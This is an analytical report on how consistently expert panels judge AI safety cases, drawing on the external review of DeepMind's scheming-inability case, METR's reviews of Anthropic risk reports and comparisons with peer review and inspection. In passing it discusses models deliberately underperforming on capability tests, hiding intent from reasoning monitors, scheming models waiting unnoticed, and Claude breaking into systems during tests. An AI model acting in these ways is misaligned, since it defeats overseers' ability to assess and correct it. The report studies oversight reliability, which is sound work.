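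A majority of the experts approved 92.7% of the cases on the first question, 91.0% on the second and 88.0% on the third. Fleiss's kappa was 0.837 on one of these questions. When experts approve about nine cases in ten, a kappa that high means two of them give the same answer roughly 97% of the time.

Agreement was much weaker in *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), where three experts reviewed 155 cases that test whether tampered files can lead an AI agent into unsafe behaviour. Each expert marked every case "accept", "revision" or "exclude", and all three chose the same option for 93 cases, or 60%. But the experts accepted 117, 130 and 144 cases. If they had accepted cases at random at those rates, all three would have agreed on about 92, so their agreement was no better than chance.

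Jin and colleagues also report that at least two of the three experts agreed on every case. This is weak evidence of consensus, because two of them never chose "exclude", which makes a three-way split very unlikely. With agreement this low, one reviewer's "accept" was little help in predicting what the other two would decide. The experts were reviewing first drafts, which the researchers later revised, so the low agreement doesn't mean that the finished tests are poor.

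### Why are some questions easier to agree on?

Both groups of experts had only a few answers to choose from, so the number of options doesn't explain the difference. The safety experts could check each case against a document. The other reviewers had to decide whether a draft was good enough, and each could apply a different standard.

The same contrast appears within a single study. Lai and colleagues also had trained annotators score the AI-generated videos. Kappa was 0.93 on whether a video preserved the dangerous starting conditions and 0.89 on whether the risky action took place. It fell to 0.72 on how well the outcome matched the expected type and severity of accident, even though the version of kappa used there gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

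Agreement varied even more widely among experts who labelled attacks on websites for *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026). Two of them agreed perfectly when sorting one set of attacks into six classes. On another set, pairs of experts scoring accuracy initially had kappas of only 0.135 to 0.235. The yes-or-no question of whether an attack was obfuscated, or disguised, produced kappas of 0.400 and 0.610 in two batches. A yes-or-no format evidently doesn't help much if experts use different thresholds for "yes".

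Initial agreement on the experts' total scores was also low, with kappas of 0.223 to 0.409, but it rose to between 0.929 and 0.967 after they calibrated their use of the scale. Such a large rise suggests that deep differences of principle did not cause the initial disagreement. On a separate validation set, agreement after calibration was lower, with ICCs of 0.718 and 0.738, so the higher figures may overstate how well the experts would agree about new material.

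Even careful experts who share the same principles can disagree when they lack information. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines why organisations give the same security flaw different severity scores. A single entry may cover two attacks, one difficult and one easy. One organisation scores the attack with the worse impact while another combines the two, and both scores can be correct given what each organisation knows. The psychiatrists had a similar problem because they knew almost nothing about the person receiving each reply. Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues, "I might imagine a different person than you do".

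The best evidence that experts can agree even about suicide risk comes from VERA-MH, a project that tests how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk. Agreement was poor at first. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians' ratings matched 48% of the time on whether a chatbot had detected the risk and 36% of the time on whether it had acted appropriately. The project then narrowed its questions and arranged them in a fixed sequence. For the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, each with brief guidance.

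*VERA-MH* (2026) reports that the resulting agreement between trained clinicians was 0.77 after correcting for chance. The earlier percentages include agreement by chance, so the real improvement is larger than a direct comparison of the figures would show. The project changed several things between the two rounds, so it is hard to tell which helped most. But the result is evidence that clinicians' judgments about suicide don't have to conflict.

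Some of the improvement may have come from leaving out the most contested questions. Clinicians can agree on whether a chatbot asked about suicide risk and still disagree about whether its reply was good for the person. The boundaries factor in the psychiatrists' study could be divided in the same way. A and C would almost certainly agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI. Whether a reply should state this is a policy question that a developer could answer before anyone rates the replies.

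## Do reviewers of a safety case find the same faults?

When psychiatrists rate a chatbot's reply, each one scores every factor, so anyone can see where they disagree. Reviewing a safety case is more open-ended. Each reviewer reads a long argument looking for faults and can miss one without leaving any trace, and the worst outcome is that every reviewer misses a serious fault.

Disagreements over faults need different treatment from disagreements over ratings. If one of six experts rates a model's uplift at 4 and the others rate it at 2, the 4 may well be a mistake, and averaging reduces its effect. But if only one of six reviewers notices that a test result contradicts the main claim, a majority vote would discard a correct finding. Pooling all the reviewers' findings and checking each one against the document makes more sense. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover a fault that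 no reviewer found.

Kappa doesn't suit this task either, because calculating it requires the number of faults that both reviewers missed, which nobody knows.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one such review. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, but some had never worked on a safety case. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for confirming evidence. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end, but was otherwise barely involved.

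The team first studied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. To prevent groupthink, each member then read DeepMind's safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then spent about six weeks on structured analysis, checking the logic, working out how the model could cause harm, weighing the evidence and writing three "counter-cases" against important parts of the argument.

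After the first readings, many of the problems that the team later developed were already on at least one member's list, and the members could see that the safety case was incomplete. How readily a member spotted problems at this stage was "clearly correlated" with experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance. The team gives no figure for this correlation, and six people would be too few to measure it precisely, but it suggests that a less experienced panel would have found fewer problems at first.

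The team did not measure agreement. It describes the early doubts only in pooled form, so readers can't tell whether all six members noticed the same problems or each noticed a different one. A second team would probably have found much the same faults if the six had agreed, but might well have found others if they hadn't. Publishing the six separate lists would help to settle this and would take very little effort.

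The reviewers needed outside knowledge to find some faults. DeepMind's argument relies on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, with no stealth involved. The other example is weaker because the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error in 2012, less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But one good counterexample is enough to damage the premise, and the reviewers would not have found it by checking only whether the argument was internally consistent.

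Reviewers can also find a fault and then fail to pursue it. At the end of the project, the team went back to its first list and found four significant doubts that nobody had followed up. One was that DeepMind treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might be partly capable of it. Another was that DeepMind asks whether the model could scheme but not how inclined it would be to try. The reviewers say they might have developed these points with more time.

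### Why the reviewers avoided numbers

Two members of the team weighed DeepMind's evidence by asking whether the test results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. In principle, a reviewer can express the answer as a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = probability of the results if the claim is true / probability of the results if it is false

Suppose a model without exceptional stealth would fail DeepMind's tests 90% of the time. One reviewer thinks a model with exceptional stealth would fail them 30% of the time, perhaps by deliberately holding back, so failure is three times as likely for a model without exceptional stealth. Another reviewer thinks holding back is more likely and estimates 60%, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. The first reviewer therefore sees the same test results as twice as strong a sign that a model lacks exceptional stealth.

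The team reported no such estimates in its main text. It explained that the probabilities were highly subjective, that the pieces of evidence overlapped, and that the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. Instead it used five verbal categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". It found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked exceptional stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that the model would lack such stealth in real use. The two members valued the exercise for making them look at the evidence from several angles but did not find its outputs directly useful.

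Research on safety cases in other industries supports caution about calculating confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, examined methods for doing this. The inventors of these methods had mostly supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with a controlled experiment. Graydon and Holloway constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. The calculations also leave out any doubts that nobody thought to enter.

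But using words instead of numbers doesn't make the judgment less subjective, and it can hide disagreement. Two reviewers who would have written 3 and 1.5 might both write "moderate".

### METR and Anthropic reach similar verdicts for different reasons

METR has repeatedly reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little catastrophic risk. In these reviews, two groups judge the same argument, often with much the same evidence.

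| METR's review | Subject | Verdict on the risk | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees it is low | Whether the models could hide bad motives |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees it is very low but not negligible | Whether Anthropic's alignment tests miss misbehaviour |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Agrees it is very low | Whether Anthropic's evidence shows this |
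| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of 15 July | Agrees it is low | Whether the models had crossed a warning threshold |

The verdicts of the four reviews look almost unanimous. The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, but found significant problems with the reasoning or evidence behind five of the 16.

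Some of these disputes were about how to interpret a fact. Anthropic took Opus 4's vulnerability to *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was very weak evidence. Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, since people would then give it fewer opportunities. METR replied that such a model might prefer to stay unnoticed and wait.

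METR found the most instructive fault by asking questions. Anthropic relied partly on reading the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, which works less well if training has taught the model to keep such thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked about this, Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. METR asked for details, and Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A second reviewer could not have found this error by reading the original text, however carefully.

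The published review also lists fewer faults than METR found. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues, and some in the final version were new.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) has two published reviews, one by METR and one by colleagues inside the company. Comparing the faults they list may overstate how often the reviewers independently agreed, because METR saw a draft of the internal review while working on its own and may have picked up some faults from it.

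By 2026, METR's agreement with Anthropic depended partly on evidence from outside the reports. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a panel that has to decide before a release won't have it.

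In the May review, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed because of evidence that came after Anthropic's original report, including METR's own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in that report. It thought a survey of how staff used the model was too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If a panel recorded only "risk is low", METR and Anthropic would appear to agree completely, although METR thought Anthropic's argument had failed. Panels should probably give separate verdicts on whether the system is safe and whether the safety case shows it.

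In November the two sides also differed on a conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reviewer who saw only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

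METR's staff did not all agree about the speed-up either. Most thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so a second panel could not repeat the assessment from the published version.

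METR's access also varied between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with so little access can find gaps in an argument but are much less likely to find a wrong answer like the one about training pressure.

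METR's record doesn't show how often it would catch a dangerous model. In all four reviews in the table it agreed that the risk was low, and a reviewer who always said "low" would have reached the same verdicts. METR's detailed criticisms are better evidence than its verdicts that it examined the arguments closely.

### What happens when researchers plant the faults?

Reviews of real safety cases show which faults people find, but not what share of them, because nobody knows how many faults the documents contain in total. For example, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) draws on faulty reasoning in real safety cases to list common fallacies, but it can't provide a detection rate.

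Researchers can measure how many faults reviewers detect by planting the faults themselves. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the journal BMJ. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

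A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors detects 29% of them. Three such reviewers would together miss about 36% of the errors (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71) if they worked independently and every error were equally easy to spot. Six would miss about 13%. Real panels would miss more, because extra reviewers tend to find the same easy errors again.

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case may have found a much larger share of its faults than journal reviewers find in a paper, because the team spent months on the review and journal reviewers spend hours. Someone could test this by planting a few known faults in a safety case before sending it to reviewers. The planted faults would have to be as subtle as real ones, or the test would overestimate the share of real faults that reviewers find.

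### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Researchers can also estimate the number of unseen faults without planting any, using a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. Software engineers have adapted the method for *inspections*, in which several people read a program or design document in search of defects.

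With two reviewers, the estimate is:

total faults = n1 · n2 / m

Suppose one reviewer of a safety case finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all the faults. If that reviewer's 10 faults are half of the total, the total is 20. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16, so both have missed an estimated four.

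With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 16 to 25 faults, so between zero and nine could remain unseen. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same fault. One reviewer might write that the tests are too narrow, and another that the model may have held back during them. Counting these as two faults instead of one lowers m from six to five, and raises the estimated total to 24 and the number unseen from four to seven.

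A more serious problem is the formula's assumption that a fault found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Some faults are easier to see than others, so this assumption fails even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose a safety case has 30 faults, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 obvious ones and a 15% chance of finding each of the 20 subtle ones. On average each reviewer finds 12 faults, and about 8.6 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 17. Since the reviewers have found about 15 between them, they would conclude that only one or two remain, when the real number is about 15.

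Shared blind spots have the same effect, but more strongly. Suppose the first example had ten more faults that neither reviewer could recognise, perhaps because both trained in the same field and take the same assumption for granted. Those faults appear on neither list, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and 14 faults remain unseen instead of four. A third reviewer with the same training would mostly find faults already listed, which would make the search look nearly complete.

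Anthropic's argument about misalignment in its August 2026 risk report has eight main claims. One of them, that its "threat modeling is sufficient", is especially exposed to this problem. A reviewer can refute it by naming an important threat that Anthropic left out. But failing to think of one is weak support for the claim if the reviewer and the company learned about AI risk from the same people.

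In *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000), Briand, El Emam and colleagues confirmed on real software inspections that the estimates can be far too low. No version of the method was accurate enough when there were too few inspectors. They recommend versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. These versions need more than two reviewers.

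The estimate can also be too high. If a security engineer and a statistician each look only for problems in their own field, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will predict a huge number of unseen faults. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case divided much of its later work similarly, with one member checking each branch of the argument before the members critiqued each other's work. Only the first readings would be suitable for the calculation, because all six members read the whole document separately.

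Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how the method might work in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The agent found three. In August, staff gathering material for METR found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

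Treating the first and last searches as two reviewers gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 3, or four incidents, which leaves none to find. The last search was also very large, which makes this result more reassuring than the formula alone. But both searches relied on AI to recognise incidents, and if Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of break-in, both could have missed it.

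## How much of the peer-review evidence applies to AI safety panels?

Few studies measure AI safety panels directly, so much of the case for doubting their verdicts is an analogy with peer review. It has three premises:

1. Peer reviewers and safety panels do similar work. In both, qualified people form an overall judgment of something complicated without an answer key.
2. Peer reviewers disagree because this kind of work is hard, not because of the way conferences and funders organise it.
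3. Safety panels have no advantage that would remove the disagreement.

If all three are true, a second safety panel would often reach a different verdict.

Safety panels' work looks similar to peer review. When psychiatrists rated chatbot replies, a single rating was about as reliable as a single grant review. But a safety case also contains factual steps that experts can check, so the comparison fits a panel's overall verdict better than each step. The other two premises are weaker, because safety panels differ from conferences in several ways.

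### Do a fixed standard, more time and better access help?

Papers compete for places at NeurIPS, but a safety panel can pass every system it reviews, or none. A fixed standard makes verdicts more consistent when most systems are far above or below it, because experts can then disagree a lot without changing the verdict.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven European teams that each analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. For an accident with a yearly chance of one in 100,000, their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. Every team that did the calculation still found the plant unacceptable, because the Dutch limit at that likelihood was 10 deaths, but they would have disagreed if the limit had been 100. The organisers had invented a dense population nearby, which pushed the estimates up.

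AI safety panels rarely have such a precise limit. NTIA, a US government agency that works on technology policy, notes that without agreed standards an AI audit may become a "multi-factored analysis". Each auditor then has to decide how much each factor matters, so the standard depends on the auditors' views.

Safety reviewers tend to get more time than peer reviewers. DeepMind's outside reviewers spent about four person-months on one safety case, far more than a conference can ask for one paper. The ammonia teams also had plenty of time in their three-year project. They had the same documents, a chance to visit the site and shared answers to their questions. All seven teams identified the most important hazards. Yet their estimates of how often the arm that unloads ammonia trucks would break or come loose ranged from once in 270 years to once in nearly 7 million years, partly because they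 took failure rates from different databases.

The teams' methods also affected their results. Six teams calculated probabilities, and all six ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely of the accidents they had in common. The seventh team counted how many separate things would have to go wrong, and ranked the rupture among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams. A panel's stated uncertainty may therefore understate how far another panel would differ.

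Access to the developer can correct errors, as when METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its account of training pressure. But it can also lead panels to different conclusions, because panels that ask different questions get different evidence.

### Does practice help, and do shared views hurt?

Safety panels have few past cases to learn from and seldom find out whether they were right. Insurance underwriters price risks for a living, so studying them is a useful way to test how much practice helps. Kahneman described on the podcast Freakonomics how he gave several dozen underwriters at one insurance company the same cases and asked each to set a premium. Noise was measured as the difference between two underwriters' premiums, as a percentage of the average of the two.

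The median difference between underwriters' premiums was 55%, strategy+business reports, and the median difference for the company's claims adjusters was 43%. If two premiums average $10,000, a 55% difference means that one underwriter asks for $7,250 and the other for $12,750. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%.

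Practice alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Good feedback might help more, but underwriters may not get much of it, because whether any one policy loses money depends largely on luck.

Safety panels have two other weaknesses, which threaten validity more than reliability. Developers choose much of the evidence, and the experts come from a small pool and often share training and views. Either weakness can lead two panels to the same wrong answer, so a safety panel could look more reliable than a grant panel and still be less accurate. Grant applicants choose their evidence too, so the difference between the two kinds of panel is partly one of degree.

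### When two inspectors judge the same place

Inspection is a closer comparison than peer review, because inspectors apply a standard and can ask questions. Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, sent two inspectors to the same primary school on the same day for *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017). Each decided separately whether the school was still "good" or needed a full inspection because it might have declined or become outstanding.

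The inspectors agreed at 22 of 24 schools. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published verdicts, is about 0.85, compared with 0.31 to 0.35 for the NeurIPS committees. The lead inspectors wanted more evidence that the school was still good at eight schools, and their colleagues wanted it at the same eight and one more.

Seeing more evidence seems to have helped the inspectors agree. In 20 of the pairs, both inspectors recorded a first impression, usually by mid-morning. Five of those pairs disagreed at first, but only two still disagreed at the end of the day.

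The study probably overstates how reliable inspectors are in general. All the schools had been good at their last inspection, and inspectors started by assuming they still were. An inspector in doubt could ask for a full inspection instead of deciding. With only 24 schools, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 98%. The education newspaper Schools Week has since pointed out that Ofsted has not repeated the study and there is no research on the reliability of its "inadequate" verdicts.

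Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 English hospital inspectors to rate the services described in the same ten short extracts from inspection reports, using a four-point scale from "inadequate" to "outstanding". Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.79 for individuals and 0.85 for simulated groups of five deciding by majority vote. These figures are high partly because the extracts described services of very different quality, and because someone else had already found and summarised the evidence.

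On one extract, 51% of inspectors chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good". In a case like that, a second group of five would reverse the first group's verdict almost half the time. Some inspectors also gave hospitals credit for improvements under way, although the regulator's policy was to rate current quality. A safety panel could split similarly over a safeguard that a developer has promised but not finished.

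The hospital study also shows that agreement within a narrow group can be misleading. On one extract, junior clinicians agreed fairly well with one another but not with other groups. A panel of only junior clinicians would have looked reliable, but a more mixed panel might well have disagreed with it.

Results from American hospitals are much worse. GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, covers 500 hospitals that both a private accreditor and state inspectors had examined. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals, and the accreditor had missed them in 123 of those 157 (78%). The accreditor gave notice of its visits, so hospitals could prepare. But the comparison is one-sided, because GAO focused on problems that only the state inspectors found. The accreditor objected that hospitals may have fixed other problems before the state inspectors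 arrived.

The state inspectors found serious deficiencies on only 2% of the roughly 11,000 requirements they checked, so an overall agreement rate would have hidden most of these misses.

Food inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, also did badly, disagreeing 60% of the time when they inspected the same premises side by side, according to Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016). An inspection report can list many violations, so two inspectors have more chances to differ than they would on a single verdict.

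The peer-review figures therefore don't carry over directly to AI safety. Trained inspectors who have a detailed handbook and a simple decision to make can agree far more than conference committees do. But even with plenty of time, experts disagree badly when they estimate the chance of rare events or try to find faults that nobody has pointed out. AI safety panels do a lot of both, so it seems safer to assume their agreement is low until someone measures it.

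### When a missed danger costs more than a delay

Releasing a dangerous AI system could be far worse than delaying a safe one. Suppose a missed danger costs 99 times as much as a needless delay, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the chance that a system is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of 99p and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − p. Release is justified only when:

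99p < 1 − p, or p < 1%

Two experts who put the danger at 0.5% and 2% both think the system is almost certainly safe, but only the lower estimate justifies release. Experts probably can't make this distinction reliably, given how much the ammonia teams' estimates differed.

The ratio of 99 is a value judgment. At a ratio of 9, the limit would be 10%. A developer should therefore choose the ratio in advance and ask the panel only for the probability, so that the verdict doesn't depend on how cautious each expert is.

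The ratio also affects how strict a panel should be. The table uses the earlier example of a three-person panel with a single-rater reliability of 0.30, where 5% of systems are dangerous. Losses are per 100 systems, and one needless delay counts as 1.

| Policy | Safe systems held back | Dangerous systems released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 5 | 495 |
| Hold back the worst-scoring 5% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 280 |
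| Hold back the worst-scoring 20% | 16 | 0.8 | 96 |
| Hold back the worst-scoring 44% | 39 | 0.1 | 51 |
| Hold back everything | 95 | 0 | 95 |

Holding back the worst-scoring 20% of systems leads to about the same overall loss as ignoring the panel and holding back everything. A system that scores just above the bottom 20% has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, well above the 1% limit. The policy with the lowest overall loss holds back 44% of systems, nearly all of them safe.

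A more reliable panel would mainly reduce the number of needless delays. With seven experts instead of three, the cheapest policy would hold back 29% of systems, and the number of safe systems held back would fall from about 39 to about 24. Developers who dislike delays therefore have a commercial reason to want reliable panels.

### Why not draw lots?

Reviewers can barely tell strong grant applications apart, so some researchers have proposed a lottery among those that are nearly tied. This is reasonable when a funder can't afford all of them and has no good way to choose. A lottery is quick, and it stops reviewers' prejudices from deciding close cases.

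Safety decisions are different because a panel doesn't have to release a fixed number of systems. If it can't rank two systems, it can hold back both. Tossing a coin is also worse than choosing the option with the smaller expected loss when the two losses are unequal. For a system with a 5% chance of being dangerous, the expected loss is 4.95 from releasing it and 0.95 from holding it back. Deciding by coin toss gives the average of the two, 2.95.

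A panel that is unsure can also ask for more tests, much as Ofsted's inspectors could ask for a full inspection. An unlucky researcher can apply to another funder, but a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Random selection is more useful for deciding which experts sit on a panel, or which verdicts a second panel should check.

### A noise audit for AI safety

NBC New York describes Kahneman's protocol for a noise audit. At least 12 experts judge two or three realistic cases without communicating, using numbers or a scale with at least five points. Beforehand, the organisers record how much disagreement they expect and how much they would accept.

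Kahneman gave Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, a formula for how noise contributes to error:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

A noise audit measures only noise. To measure bias as well, the organisers would need some cases with known answers, such as a safety case with planted faults.

For AI safety, two organisations could each recruit a panel and give it the same dossier. Each panel would report the chance of danger, whether the developer's argument holds, and the faults it found. The organisers would also have to decide whether the panels share the developer's answers to their questions. If both panels saw every answer, as the ammonia teams did, the audit would measure only differences in judgment. If each panel saw only the answers to its own questions, the audit would also capture differences in what the panels thought to ask.

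Keeping the panels apart takes some effort. Schools Week reported that in an earlier Ofsted pilot at seven schools, some inspectors had "spoken frequently" and two pairs submitted a single shared verdict. Many AI safety experts already know one another. The audit would work best before the developer publishes the dossier, since public commentary could influence both panels.

If each panel needed as much time as DeepMind's reviewers, one dossier would take about eight person-months. Testing one dossier could show that its verdict depends on the panel, but not how often panels agree. Ofsted originally wanted about 80 schools so that it could estimate agreement to within 10 percentage points. Eighty dossiers would take more than 50 person-years. An option that takes less work is to have 12 experts each spend two days on each of three shortened dossiers, a total of 72 working days. This would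 measure how much individuals differ, but not how much panels differ after discussion.

No AI developer or evaluator appears to have published an audit of this kind with two separate panels, and there is little pressure to do so. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for reporting AI evaluations, finds that most existing regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting.

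Repeat inspections are already routine in American health care. The *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) from CMS, which runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, describes how state inspectors visit a sample of accredited facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The inspectors, who don't know what the accreditor found, carried out 315 of these checks in the 2019 fiscal year, before the pandemic interrupted them. CMS has also been piloting a check in which observers watch the accreditor's inspectors at work. This avoids a second inspection, but it can't show whether a separate team would have reached the same verdict.

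## How many experts are needed, and how should their scores be combined?

An organisation that can't afford a second panel can still enlarge the first one. This will probably help less than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, because experts who trained together, read the same dossier and trust the same tests tend to make the same errors.

### Why extra experts help less and less

Suppose each expert's error has variance s², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of c. The error variance of the average of k experts' scores is then:

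s² · (c + (1 − c)/k)

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first doesn't. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes c as a constant penalty that a group can't reduce by adding experts.

Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent experts who would do equally well. If c is 0.4, three experts do as well as 1.7 independent ones, seven do as well as 2.1, and twenty do as well as 2.3. A panel of any size does no better than 1/c independent experts, which is 2.5 in this case.

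Adding a different kind of expert helps much more. If a fourth person joins three of these experts and makes errors of the same size but unrelated to theirs, the four are equivalent to 2.5 independent experts, the same as an unlimited number of the original kind. On a panel of virologists, the fourth person might be a security engineer. But someone who knows less about the subject will probably make larger errors, which cancels some of the gain.

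Measuring c requires cases with known answers, which safety panels rarely have. Some of the clearest measurements come from AI models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify pairs of sentences and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

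Human annotators did better. Kohli estimates that ten of them were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison is biased in the humans' favor, because any mistake that most of them made counted as the right answer. The correlation among AI safety experts is unknown, so 0.4 is only an illustration.

### How many is enough?

Published answers for grant review range from four reviewers to 38,416. The range is so wide mainly because researchers aim for different levels of precision. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* uses a standard formula:

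n = (1.96 · σ / L)²

If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of one point, a margin of error of one point at 95% confidence requires four reviewers. A margin of half a point requires 16, and a margin of a hundredth of a point requires 38,416.

The formula also assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If the errors have a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of 0.4, the margin cannot fall below 1.24 points, so a panel of any size would miss even the one-point target.

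Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, simulated panels of different sizes by resampling nine independent scores for each of 100 Canadian fellowship applications. The benefit of adding reviewers tailed off at about five. But the simulation tested how often decisions changed when one more reviewer joined an existing panel, and two entirely separate panels of five would disagree more often than that.

Radiologists seem to benefit from slightly larger groups. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooling their judgments reduced missed cases and false alarms, and the gains levelled off at around nine people. The pooled judgments were also better than those of the best radiologist in the group.

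A safety panel of five to nine experts therefore seems reasonable. Beyond that, money is probably better spent on recruiting experts from a different field or on a second panel.

### Averages, votes and vetoes

Suppose seven experts rate from 0 to 4 how much a model would help an attacker, and a score of 3 or more counts as dangerous. Their scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
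|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.14 | Clear |
| Median (the middle score) | 2 | Clear |
| Trimmed mean (without the highest and lowest scores) | 2 | Clear |
| Majority vote | 2 of 7 say "dangerous" | Clear |
| Single-expert veto | At least 1 says "dangerous" | Block |

The mean is the most sensitive to a single score. If the 4 were a slip for 0, correcting it would lower the mean to 1.57 but leave the median at 2. The median's stability is also a drawback, because it would stay at 2 even if both of the worried experts gave a 4. With an odd number of experts, the median reaches the danger line exactly when a majority of the scores do, so the median and a majority vote always give the same result. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median, but here it discards the 4, the score most worth investigating.

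Averages and majority votes work badly when only a few experts notice a danger, as with faults in a safety case. Suppose each of seven independent experts spots a real danger 40% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe system 5% of the time. The table shows the effect of raising the number of objections needed to block a system. Losses are per 100 systems, five of them dangerous, and a needless delay counts as a loss of 1.

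| Objections needed | Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems blocked | Cost if a missed danger costs 99 | Cost if a missed danger costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
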